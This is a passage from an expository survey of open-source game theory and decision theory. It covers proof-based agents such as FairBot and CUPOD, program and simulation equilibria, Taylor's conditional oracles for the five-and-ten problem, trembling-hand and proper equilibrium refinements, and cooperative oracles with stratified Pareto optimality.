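Neither FairBot nor CUPOD could run as described, because there are infinitely many possible proofs. A practical version would stop after checking all proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, it cannot prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot when the limit is 10 characters, because no proof of DefectBot's behaviour is that short, but defects when the limit is a billion.

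In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. If the proof system can prove, for all large k, that a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, then the statement is true for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with the same large enough limit therefore cooperate, and two such CUPODs defect.

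Two FairBots cooperate, but when Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. Löb's theorem avoids this regress because Ψ refers to itself directly.

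The theorem does not give a useful value for the threshold, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding one as an open problem. Searching through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, though Critch and colleagues note that the programs could check the known proof first and finish almost immediately.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that a limited FairBot defects against a limited CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They set up a proof system in which swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot and CUPOD into each other, so the two must take opposite actions when they play each other.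 FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects. The result holds for every k in this proof system and agrees with the last column of the table.

For some pairs of programs, we still don't know the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove within k characters that the program will cooperate, which requires proving that a search of the same length fails. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic. The game is not indeterminate, because it has exactly one outcome even though we don't know which.

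### Choosing the program

So far the programs have been fixed. Suppose instead that two people each choose a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and that each program can read the other. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

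The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used here, two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. A player who switches to another program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, for the same reason. So are two DefectBots, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has several equilibria when players choose programs, but only one when they choose actions.

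There are in fact infinitely many. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the expected payoffs are

u₁ = 1 − p + 2q and u₂ = 1 − q + 2p.

Each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, and the other can hold them to 1 by also defecting. According to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the players can produce them by choosing independently and each player gets at least this guaranteed minimum. Tennenholtz restricts the programs to ones that always halt. In this game, the payoff condition is that q lies between p/2 and 2p.

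Suppose the first player cooperates half the time and the second always cooperates. Their payoffs are 2.5 and 1, which only just meets the condition. Both people submit a program that plays its side's part in this arrangement if the other program is an exact copy, and otherwise defects. The second player gets only 1 but could not get more by switching programs. Swapping the roles gives the second player 2.5 and the first player 1, so the two people prefer different programs.

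Even people who agree on the outcome can fail to reach it. Cooper and colleagues imagine that someone in a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot. It might have an extra space in one line. Each version cooperates with its own copies, but the two versions defect on each other:

| First player's program, second player's program | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Original, original | 2, 2 |
| Original, variant | 1, 1 |
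| Variant, original | 1, 1 |
| Variant, variant | 2, 2 |

This has the same structure as the game that Nash called unsolvable, with a milder penalty for failing to match. Each person wants to submit whatever the other submits, and nothing in the game favours one version over the other. Proof theory determines what any pair of these programs will do, but it doesn't help the people choose between them.

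FairBot solves this problem, since FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, and even their proof systems can differ to some extent. But no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues observe that for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. They add that programs modelled on FairBot turn games with several attractive outcomes into coordination or bargaining problems, but "do not provide insight on how to resolve those sorts of conflicts".

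Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium relies on the people who submit the programs to choose rationally. FairBot's designer, rather than FairBot itself, weighs the options by predicting what the other designer will submit, and so faces the same problem as the two hunters.

### Programs that run each other

Proofs may be hard to find when the other program is, for example, a large neural network. A program can instead simulate its opponent. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018), a small chance of unconditional cooperation stops the simulations from going on forever. Because these programs respond to what their opponents do, adding a space to an opponent's code doesn't change their response. Cooper and colleagues ask how many of Tennenholtz's equilibria can be achieved through simulation.

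If the programs share a source of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the guaranteed minimum. Without shared randomness, some equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs detect this only in their simulations, each independently and with probability at most 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 pieces he would get if everyone cooperated, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

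Cooper and colleagues extend this negative result to a broad class of simulation-based programs. As with the averaged oracle, the problem is that the coin flips are separate, which here prevents the two punishers from coordinating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving to more robust programs hardly reduces the number of equilibria to choose from. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared randomness is unnecessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, and the formulas for u₁ and u₂ have this form. Simulation can therefore support every payoff pair in the folk theorem except those in which a player gets exactly 1.

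### Letting a population choose

Duclaux and colleagues instead took eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, DefectBot and an unconditional cooperator, and computed all the equilibria of the game in which two players choose among them. The equilibria form three groups. In one the players always cooperate, in another they always defect, and the third is a single mixed equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18.

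They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The population became fully cooperative from every random starting point they tried. FairBot can displace DefectBot because both earn the same against DefectBot, where everyone defects, but FairBot earns more against other FairBots. Mutual defection is therefore not a strict equilibrium in the program game, and even a few FairBots can displace a population of DefectBots.

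The result depends on which programs are available. In a population of only DefectBots and unconditional cooperators, DefectBot always earns more and takes over. Someone has to write FairBot before selection can favour it, and in the experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit the programs. Even in the cooperative populations, the final mixture varied with the starting point. Sometimes only FairBot survived, but more often it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and with a program that cooperates with whatever cooperates with them. These three cooperate with one another and earn the same, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others.

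## Small random errors as a selection rule

An agent that predicts its own choice can have several fixed points even if it only has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If x is the probability that it takes the $10, its expected payoff given that it does so is

10x / x.

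This equals 10 for every positive x. When x is 0, it is 0/0, which is undefined, so an agent that is certain to take the $5 has no proper estimate for the $10. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's software fills this gap with a low number, such as $0, and the agent takes the $5, as it predicted.

An ordinary reflective oracle does not help because it can give arbitrary answers about what follows an event of probability 0, as *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (Taylor, 2018) points out. The agent can consistently take the $5 while expecting something bad to follow if it takes the $10, or vice versa. Either expectation is an off-path belief, a belief about what would follow an action the agent never takes. Experience never tests such beliefs, so it cannot correct them.

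Causal decision theory gives a defined answer because the agent imagines something forcing it to take each action in turn. It then takes the $10. But Taylor notes that in a deterministic world, forcing the agent to take the action it would not otherwise take would break a physical law, which could have consequences of its own.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a version of the problem for agents that search for proofs. Let X be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and suppose the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of X. If X is provable, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, and the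 agent takes the $5. One proposed remedy is to withhold the agent's source code from the proof system, but this reintroduces a barrier between the agent and the world it reasons about.

Taylor observed that the evidential agent's bad fixed point is "extremely unstable". If the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10, it estimates the value of doing so at exactly $10 and then prefers it. Most fixed points are more stable. When confidence made Anna more likely to run, a forecast of 0 was correct, and a slightly wrong forecast of 1% gave her only a 0.03% chance of running. We might therefore use small errors as a selection rule and keep only the fixed points that survive them.

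### Trembling hands

Economists had adopted a rule of this kind decades earlier. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed requiring equilibrium play in every subgame, to rule out equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that the players never reach. His *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) showed that this requirement did not rule out all such equilibria and proposed a stricter test.

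In the test, now called trembling-hand perfection, players sometimes choose the wrong strategy by accident. We take a sequence of games in which every player must play every strategy with at least some small probability, and let these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these games. Selten proved that every finite game whose players never forget what they have seen and done has at least one such equilibrium.

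Suppose there are no hares in the forest, so each hunter either hunts stag or stays at home. They get 4 each if both hunt and nothing otherwise. Both staying at home is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who goes out alone gains nothing. But if the other hunter goes out by accident with probability ε, hunting has an expected payoff of 4ε and staying at home has a payoff of 0. Hunting is better for any positive ε, so the test removes this equilibrium and leaves only the one in which both hunt as trembling-hand perfect.

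When hares are worth 3, the test removes no equilibria. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter hunts stag with probability above 3/4, and rare errors cannot move that probability from near 0 or near 1 past the threshold. Every strict equilibrium survives because small enough errors cannot make deviating worthwhile. The mixed equilibrium also survives, since the hunters already use both strategies with positive probability.

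The *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), written after a one-day workshop whose participants included Taylor, applies the test to reflective oracles. It adds a little noise to every oracle call, takes an oracle that is reflective for the noisy programs, and lets the noise shrink to zero.

Small random errors usually change little, as the truth-teller shows. Suppose each call returns a fair coin flip with probability ε and the oracle's answer otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the truth-teller returns 1 with probability (1 − ε)x + ε/2. This is above 1/2 when x = 1, below 1/2 when x = 0, and exactly 1/2 when x = 1/2, so all three solutions survive. Noise matters only if the threshold is 0 or 1. If the query is instead whether the truth-teller returns 1 with probability greater than 0, the solutions without noise are x = 0 and x = 1. Noise always gives the truth-teller some chance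 of returning 1, so the oracle must answer 1 and only x = 1 remains.

### Taylor's conditional oracles

Taylor used the same idea to build an evidential agent that always takes the $10. The construction starts from a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. A query names four of them, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and asks whether

P(m₁ = 1 given n₁ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 given n₂ = 1).

A conditional oracle is a complete list of yes-or-no answers to these queries. Since there are finitely many programs, there are finitely many lists. The programs consult a list drawn at random from a distribution Q, and Q is fully mixed if it gives every list a positive probability.

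Taylor then defines what makes answers correct. Suppose the programs run with a list drawn from Q. Q "weakly leads to" a distribution Q′ over lists if a list drawn from Q′ is certain to answer every query about the programs' behavior correctly, with any answer allowed for a tie. To avoid dividing by zero, Taylor multiplies both sides of the comparison by the probabilities of the two conditions. If either condition has probability 0, both sides become 0, which counts as a tie. A distribution that weakly leads to itself can therefore give worthless answers about actions that the agent never takes.

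The stricter relation, "leads to", removes this freedom in three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs (Q, Q′) in which Q is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′.
2. Add every pair that is a limit of such pairs. This is called taking the closure.
3. For each Q, add all weighted averages of the distributions Q′ now paired with it.

A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself. If an action has probability 0, answers about it must now be limits of answers that were correct when the action had a small positive probability, or averages of such limits.

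Taylor proves that a reflective distribution exists by applying Kakutani's theorem to this relation. The third step makes the set assigned to each Q convex, and Taylor shows that the relation's graph is closed. The set must also be non-empty, even when Q is not fully mixed. To show this, Taylor takes a straight line from a fully mixed distribution to Q. Every point on the line before Q is fully mixed and has an acceptable Q′. As the points approach Q, a subsequence of these Q′s converges, and its limit belongs to the set for Q because the graph is closed.

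The agent checks only whether utility is more likely to be 1 given that it takes the first action than given that it takes the second. In the five-and-ten problem, let utility be 1 for taking the $10 and 0 for taking the $5. Under any fully mixed Q, the agent takes the $10 on some of the lists and the $5 on others, so both actions have positive probability. Utility is then certain to be 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, so the agent takes the $10 under every Q′ that such a Q leads to. The same holds for limits and averages of these distributions, and therefore for every reflective distribution.

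### When there are three actions

For more than two actions, Taylor split the agent into a chain of smaller agents. The first either takes the first action or hands over to the second, which chooses between the remaining actions. If the first never handed over, the second might have no reason to choose well. Taylor argued that fully mixed oracles prevent this, and proved that the chain works in an example with a third, better option.

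The argument does not hold in general, as Taylor reported in a comment below the post. Suppose the first agent chooses between a utility of 0 and handing over to a second agent, which chooses between expected utilities of 1/2 and 1. The first can hand over while the second always settles for 1/2, because the second estimates that if it chose 1, the first would have chosen 0.

Such an estimate can arise, for example, if the first agent takes 0 and the second chooses 1 in 1% of cases. In 0.01% of cases, the first hands over and the second chooses 1. In another 0.01%, the first takes 0 and the second chooses 1/2. In all other cases, the first hands over and the second chooses 1/2. Given that the second chooses 1, the first has handed over only about once in a hundred times, so the expected utility is about 0.01. Given that the second chooses 1/2, the expected utility is almost 1/2. If all the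 errors shrink to zero but the 0.01% figures shrink faster than the 1%, the bad choice remains in the limit.

Taylor described this as an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability 0. A query that could return more than two answers would avoid the problem by letting one agent choose among all three actions. But Taylor considered the problem serious for sequential decisions and for games in which several players share the same payoff, where separate agents actually make the choices.

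### Several agents with one conditional oracle

When several agents consult the same conditional oracle, their errors can be correlated, because one draw supplies the answers to all of them. This matters a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate 97% of the time, both defect 2% of the time, and each defects alone 0.5% of the time. A player who cooperates has almost certainly met a cooperator, and the expected payoff is 1.99. Given that a player defects, the other has probably defected too, and the expected payoff is

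(0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 2.5 = 1.4.

Cooperating looks better, so the oracle tells both players to cooperate. This remains true as the errors shrink in proportion, and mutual cooperation survives.

Mutual defection also survives. If both players intend to defect and each independently cooperates by accident 1% of the time, cooperating has an average payoff of 0.02 and defecting has an average payoff of 1.02. The causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues always defect in this game. Taylor's agents can cooperate or defect, depending on whether the errors tend to happen together.

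The *MIRIx Stanford report* had already found that mutual cooperation could be an "evidential equilibrium" under its definition of the term. A commenter then argued that the definition reduced to a very weak condition. For each alternative action by one player, there only has to be some action by the other that would leave the first no better off. The errors can then be chosen so that this action always accompanies the deviation. The person who replied to the comment agreed that the definition was probably wrong and offered a replacement, which also turned out to be faulty.

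In Stag Hunt, conditional oracles allow infinitely many equilibria. If a distribution over outcomes makes both actions look equally good to each player, the oracle may give any answer, and the distribution reproduces itself. Hunting hare always pays 3, so hunting stag must also pay 3 on average. This happens when the players are three times as likely to hunt stag together as each is to hunt it alone. For example, both could hunt stag 30% of the time, each could hunt stag alone 10% of the time, and both could hunt hare 50% of the time. The mixed Nash equilibrium belongs to this family, and every member pays each player 3. There is also a separate equilibrium in which both players always hunt stag and each gets 4.

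Chicken has many equilibria too. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say that they get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both outcomes in which only one driver swerves survive the selection rule. So does mutual swerving, provided that drivers who go straight by accident tend to do so together. There is also a continuous family of fully mixed equilibria, in which each driver's average payoff can be anything between 1 and 2.

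### Two agents that copy each other

Errors have the most influence when nothing else determines the outcome. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each match the other's probability of cooperating. If both cooperate with probability q, the only condition is q = q, so every q from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

Now let each agent make an error with probability ε, and let it cooperate with probability r when it does. The two cooperation probabilities satisfy

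q₁ = (1 − ε)q₂ + εr and q₂ = (1 − ε)q₁ + εr.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives q₁ − q₂ = −(1 − ε)(q₁ − q₂), which is possible only if the two are equal. Calling the common value q, we get

q = (1 − ε)q + εr,

so εq = εr, and q = r. The size of ε has dropped out. Errors of one in a billion select a single fixed point, and which one depends entirely on what the agents do when they err. If they cooperate by mistake, they always cooperate. If they defect by mistake, they always defect.

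The relative frequency of errors also matters. Suppose the first agent errs only by cooperating and the second only by defecting. If the first errs twice as often as the second, both cooperate about two-thirds of the time, however rare the errors are. In the five-and-ten problem, any error led to the $10, so we only needed to know that errors were possible. To predict what the copying agents do, we would also need to know which errors each agent makes and their relative frequency.

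The outcome can depend on how players would respond to an event of probability 0. In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, each player sees an accurate sample of what the other will do, together with the other's prediction of the first player, and so on. Each strategy must also specify a response to an empty prediction, which players receive with probability 0. To find the outcome, we give a randomly chosen player an empty prediction, let the other respond to that player's choice, and continue in turn. The long-run frequencies in this sequence give the predictions. If both players copy what they see, they cooperate forever if their response to an empty prediction is to cooperate, and defect forever if it is to defect.

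### Errors that a designer puts in

The case r = 1 is Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of them meet, the simulations continue until some copy cooperates without running another simulation, and cooperation then passes back up the chain. With ε = 0.01, the chain has an average length of 100. If the program defected with probability ε instead, the simulations would still stop, but both programs would defect.

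In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld compares the clause to the first round of tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Filan remarks that plain copying could also work with a reflective oracle, but that the result would depend on the oracle.

The bot has to be a good reply to itself as well as cooperate with itself. With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates with probability p against it gets

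1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best reply. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) sets the limit at 2/3, because cooperation in its game gives the other player 3 instead of 2. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε.

A similar program, NicerBot, predicts how likely its opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with that probability plus ε. Two NicerBots cooperate with each other, but *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still receives full cooperation, so it gains by occasionally defecting.

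Oesterheld also proves that the ε-grounded bot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot of Barasz and colleagues. The bot copies FairBot's cooperation, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the bot will. PA can therefore prove that if the bot's cooperation is provable, the bot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the bot cooperates. The deliberate error causes difficulty only with PrudentBot, which requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Because the ε-grounded bot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, Oesterheld relaxes this test to require defection with probability at least θ, where θ ≤ 1 − ε.

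With three players, the simulations in the simple version may never end. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program which simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε creates 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is nearly two when ε is small. In their version, each program draws a simulation depth at the start and gives smaller depths to the programs it simulates, so the process has to stop.

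### Stricter tests

Trembling-hand perfection asks only that some pattern of errors support an equilibrium, and this pattern may be implausible. Return to the forest without hares, and let each hunter also be able to start a fire. Both hunters always get the same payoff:

| | Other hunts | Other stays home | Other starts a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 4 | 0 | −9 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Start a fire | −9 | −7 | −7 |

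Although neither hunter wants to start a fire, adding that option makes the equilibrium in which both stay at home trembling-hand perfect. Suppose a hunter who means to stay at home starts a fire by accident with probability ε and goes hunting by accident with probability ε². Against this hunter, the expected payoff is 4ε² − 9ε from hunting and −7ε from staying at home, so staying at home is better when ε is small.

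Myerson (1978) introduced proper equilibrium in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. It requires mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be much rarer than mistakes that lose less. When the other hunter stays at home, hunting by accident loses nothing, while starting a fire loses 7. Accidental hunting must therefore be far more common than accidental fires, which makes hunting the better choice and removes the equilibrium again. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. Both strict equilibria of Stag Hunt are proper, since neither depends on which errors are more common.

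A more recent refinement, from Huang, Kline and Man's *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), allows correlated errors. Players follow a mediator's recommendations, but the mediator sometimes sends the wrong ones. A correlated equilibrium passes if it is a limit of fully mixed distributions under which players do best to follow every recommendation that keeps a positive probability in the limit. Because the mistakes have a single source, one fault can affect several players at once, and the players agree about how likely each fault is. Adding a duplicate of an existing strategy does not change which equilibria pass.

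Under this refinement, the mediator never recommends a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Both hunters therefore go out when there are no hares. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the refinement allows only mutual defection, even though its errors can be as correlated as those of a conditional oracle. A player who considers disobeying the mediator treats the other player's recommendation as fixed, while Taylor's agents treat their own choice as evidence about what the other does.

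In Stag Hunt, however, correlated perfection does not rule out any correlated equilibrium. Huang and colleagues prove that if one correlated equilibrium passes, so does any other in which the mediator recommends no additional strategies to any player. The mixed Nash equilibrium of Stag Hunt uses every strategy and passes, so every correlated equilibrium of the game passes too.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, required robustness to every small error, not just some convenient ones. A single equilibrium may not meet this requirement, so they applied it to sets of equilibria. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) describes the general form of their definitions, in which a stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria with some robustness property. In the standard version, every game with small enough trembles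 must have an equilibrium close to the set.

We can apply the same demand to the two copying agents. For every r from 0 to 1, some errors lead to q = r, so the only closed set that is robust to all errors contains every fixed point. Errors therefore rule out fixed points only if we assume particular errors, and that assumption determines the answer.

Stag Hunt has the opposite problem, because each strict equilibrium is robust to every small error and so forms a stable set by itself. Kohlberg and Mertens did not try to choose between a better and a worse strict equilibrium. They considered that choice a question about the bargaining before the game.

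## Choosing the outcome that is best for the agents involved

Two Prisoner's Dilemma players who each match the other's probability of cooperating can settle on any probability q, and small errors select one only if we know what the errors are. The players themselves have a clear preference. If both cooperate with probability q, each expects a payoff of

1 − q + 2q = 1 + q,

so both do best when q is 1. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed using such preferences as a selection rule. The idea, which is joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, is to choose among reflective oracles by how well the programs that consult them do. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. A cooperative oracle is, roughly, a reflective oracle whose fixed point is Pareto optimal for the programs that depend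 on each other.

The rule only chooses among fixed points. Each program still follows its source code, and the oracle must still answer queries about it correctly. Two best-responding agents in Stag Hunt have three fixed points, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 4 for each agent, so the rule selects the one in which both hunt stag. Economists use the term "payoff dominance" for this preference for the equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agents have only one fixed point, so they defect even with a cooperative oracle.

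*Cooperative Oracles* proves, in its section on bargaining, that a Pareto-optimal fixed point always exists under fairly mild conditions. Suppose each player has a rule that says which of its own strategies it is willing to play, given what everyone does. If the rules meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, there is at least one profile that everyone is willing to play. We can then select the profiles of this kind that are best for the first player, from those the ones that are best for the second, and so on. Any profile left at the end is Pareto optimal, because an alternative that hurt nobody would have to tie with it for each player in turn, so it would help nobody.

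### A jailer with no power

We can add a jailer who has no actions and wants the two prisoners to do badly, with utility −u₁ − u₂. Raising q helps the prisoners and hurts the jailer, and lowering it does the reverse, so every value of q is Pareto optimal and the rule no longer selects one. The problem is general because an oracle answers queries about all programs, and Garrabrant points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function.

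The solution in *Cooperative Oracles* is to ignore spectators. A player depends on those whose actions can affect its utility or the strategies it is willing to play. It also depends on anyone they depend on, and on itself. Among programs, one depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other programs. Write i ≼ j if player j depends on player i. A change from outcome r to outcome r′ is a stratified Pareto improvement for player i if it meets three conditions:

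1. Uᵢ(r′) > Uᵢ(r), so player i gains.
2. Uⱼ(r′) ≥ Uⱼ(r) whenever j ≼ i, so nobody that player i depends on loses.
3. r′ₖ = rₖ unless i ≼ k, so players who do not depend on player i behave as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement among the fixed points.

Suppose both prisoners' probability of cooperating rises from 0.2 to 1. The first prisoner gains, and so does the second, the only other player the first depends on. The third condition has no effect here because everyone depends on the first prisoner. The change is therefore a stratified Pareto improvement, even though the jailer loses. The jailer would like to change back to 0.2, but this would make both prisoners worse off, which violates the second condition. It would also violate the third, because it would alter the prisoners' behaviour although neither depends on the jailer. Only full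 cooperation is stratified Pareto optimal.

With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists, and we can construct one group by group. We start with players who all depend on each other and on nobody else, such as the two prisoners, choose a Pareto-optimal outcome for them, and treat their behaviour as fixed. We then do the same for a group that depends only on itself and on players already dealt with, and continue until nobody is left. No player then has a stratified improvement, because it would have to leave the earlier groups' behaviour unchanged and improve on the outcome chosen for the player's own group, which was already Pareto-optimal.

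### Is the new test weaker or stronger?

Readers of the definition disagreed about this. One argued that nobody can end up worse off, because the second condition protects the players that player i depends on and the third leaves everyone else as they were. If so, every stratified improvement would be an ordinary Pareto improvement, and the new test would rule out no more outcomes than the old one.

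The argument fails because the two conditions don't cover players who depend on player i but whom player i does not depend on, such as the jailer. Cooperation with probability 0.2 is Pareto optimal when we count the jailer, but it is not stratified Pareto optimal.

The objection is partly right, because the third condition excludes some ordinary improvements. Suppose two people walking towards each other in a corridor each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A bystander prefers that they keep left. If both walkers keep right, changing to the left would help the bystander and hurt nobody. But it would change the behaviour of two people who do not depend on the bystander, so it is not a stratified improvement. Keeping right is therefore stratified Pareto optimal but not Pareto optimal, and neither test is stricter than the other. A later version of the third condition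 holds the players' utilities fixed instead of their actions. Under that version, the bystander's preference selects keeping left.

### An endless chain of players

The proof for finitely many players starts with a group that depends on nobody else, but an infinite set of players may not contain one. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example with one player for every integer. Player i outputs a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as high as possible. Player i must output half of the previous player's number if that number is positive, and may output anything if it is 0.

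Positive outputs double at each step backwards along the chain but cannot exceed 1, so in any consistent outcome either everyone outputs 0 or there is a first player with a positive output. If the player just before that one instead outputs 1, and the players after it output 1/2, 1/4 and so on, that earlier player gains while the players it depends on still output 0. Some later players may lose, but this still counts as a stratified improvement. The same step then works for the player before that, and so on forever. If everyone outputs 0, any player can start such a sequence. So no consistent outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone. If the players were numbered from 1 upwards, player 1 would output 1 and this problem would not arise.

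To restore existence, we take a closure and call an outcome almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. In the chain, player i has no improvement if an earlier player has started the sequence, because player i can then output only half of its predecessor's number. If the starting player outputs 1 and we move the start further and further back, player i's number shrinks towards 0, and so does everyone else's. The outcome in which everyone outputs 0 is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player.

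The all-0 outcome is also the only one that passes the weaker test. If another outcome passed, some player m would have the first positive number, and player m − 1 would output 0. But every outcome that is stratified optimal for player m − 1 gives player m − 1 a positive number and player m half of that number, so in any limit where player m − 1 outputs 0, player m must output 0 too. The weaker test therefore selects the one consistent outcome that is worst for everybody. *Cooperative Oracles* defends the test as the most we could hope for, since the players respond continuously to one another and the all-0 outcome is arbitrarily close to outcomes that a given player cannot improve.

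The general existence proof uses compactness. For any finite set of players, the outcomes that pass the weaker test for all of them form a non-empty closed set. Any finite number of these sets share an outcome, so all of them must share one, because the space of outcomes is compact. That outcome passes the test for every player.

### From outcomes to oracles

Garrabrant later stopped working on the subject, and a researcher writing as Diffractor continued it. Diffractor applied the same argument to whole oracles and sketched a proof that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every program. The oracle can also be fully stratified Pareto optimal for every finite group of programs that query it only about each other. Such groups cover most of the games economists study.

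A further theorem applies to games with finitely many players and finitely many actions each, where the players' programs always halt and query the oracle only about one another. If each player's strategy also varies continuously with everyone's action probabilities, then every Pareto-optimal fixed point of the game has a cooperative oracle that leads the players to it.

Continuity is a strict requirement. Best responses in Matching Pennies are discontinuous, so the theorem covers only an approximation of a best responder, one that switches very quickly but smoothly. For best responders with two actions, we can instead use the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, which gives a reflective oracle for every Nash equilibrium. Other discontinuous programs pose a difficulty because their possible responses may not form a convex set.

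For example, suppose one program flips a fair coin and another asks the oracle whether the first returns 1 with probability greater than one half. This is a borderline query, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability s. If the answer is 0, the second program takes action C. If it is 1, the program asks again, taking action A if the second answer is 1 and action B if it is 0. The probabilities of A, B and C are

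s², s(1 − s) and 1 − s.

With s = 1/2, the program takes A 25% of the time, B 25% and the third option 50%. With s = 1, it always takes A. The average of these two responses is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this average, because the program takes A 62.5% of the time only if s is about 0.79, and it then takes B about 16.6% of the time instead of 12.5%. The set of responses is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to it.

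### Ties, tiny influences and stingy partners

Even when a cooperative oracle exists, it may not be unique. Suppose one friend prefers going to the cinema and another prefers playing a board game at home. Each gets 3 if both do the activity that friend prefers, 2 if both do the other activity, and 0 if they split up. Each tends to go where the other is more likely to go, so each friend's probability of choosing the cinema rises rapidly but continuously as the other's passes one half. There are three fixed points: both go to the cinema, both stay at home, or each flips a coin, which gives each an average of 1.25. A cooperative oracle excludes the coin flips. The friends always end up together because they consult the same oracle, but where they go depends on which cooperative oracle it is.

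The choice can also be open in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the first player is willing to cooperate with any probability up to the other's, and the second always cooperates. The first player's probability p can then be anything from 0 to 1, giving the first player a payoff of 3 − p and the second 2p. Every value of p is Pareto optimal, so *Cooperative Oracles* chooses one arbitrarily.

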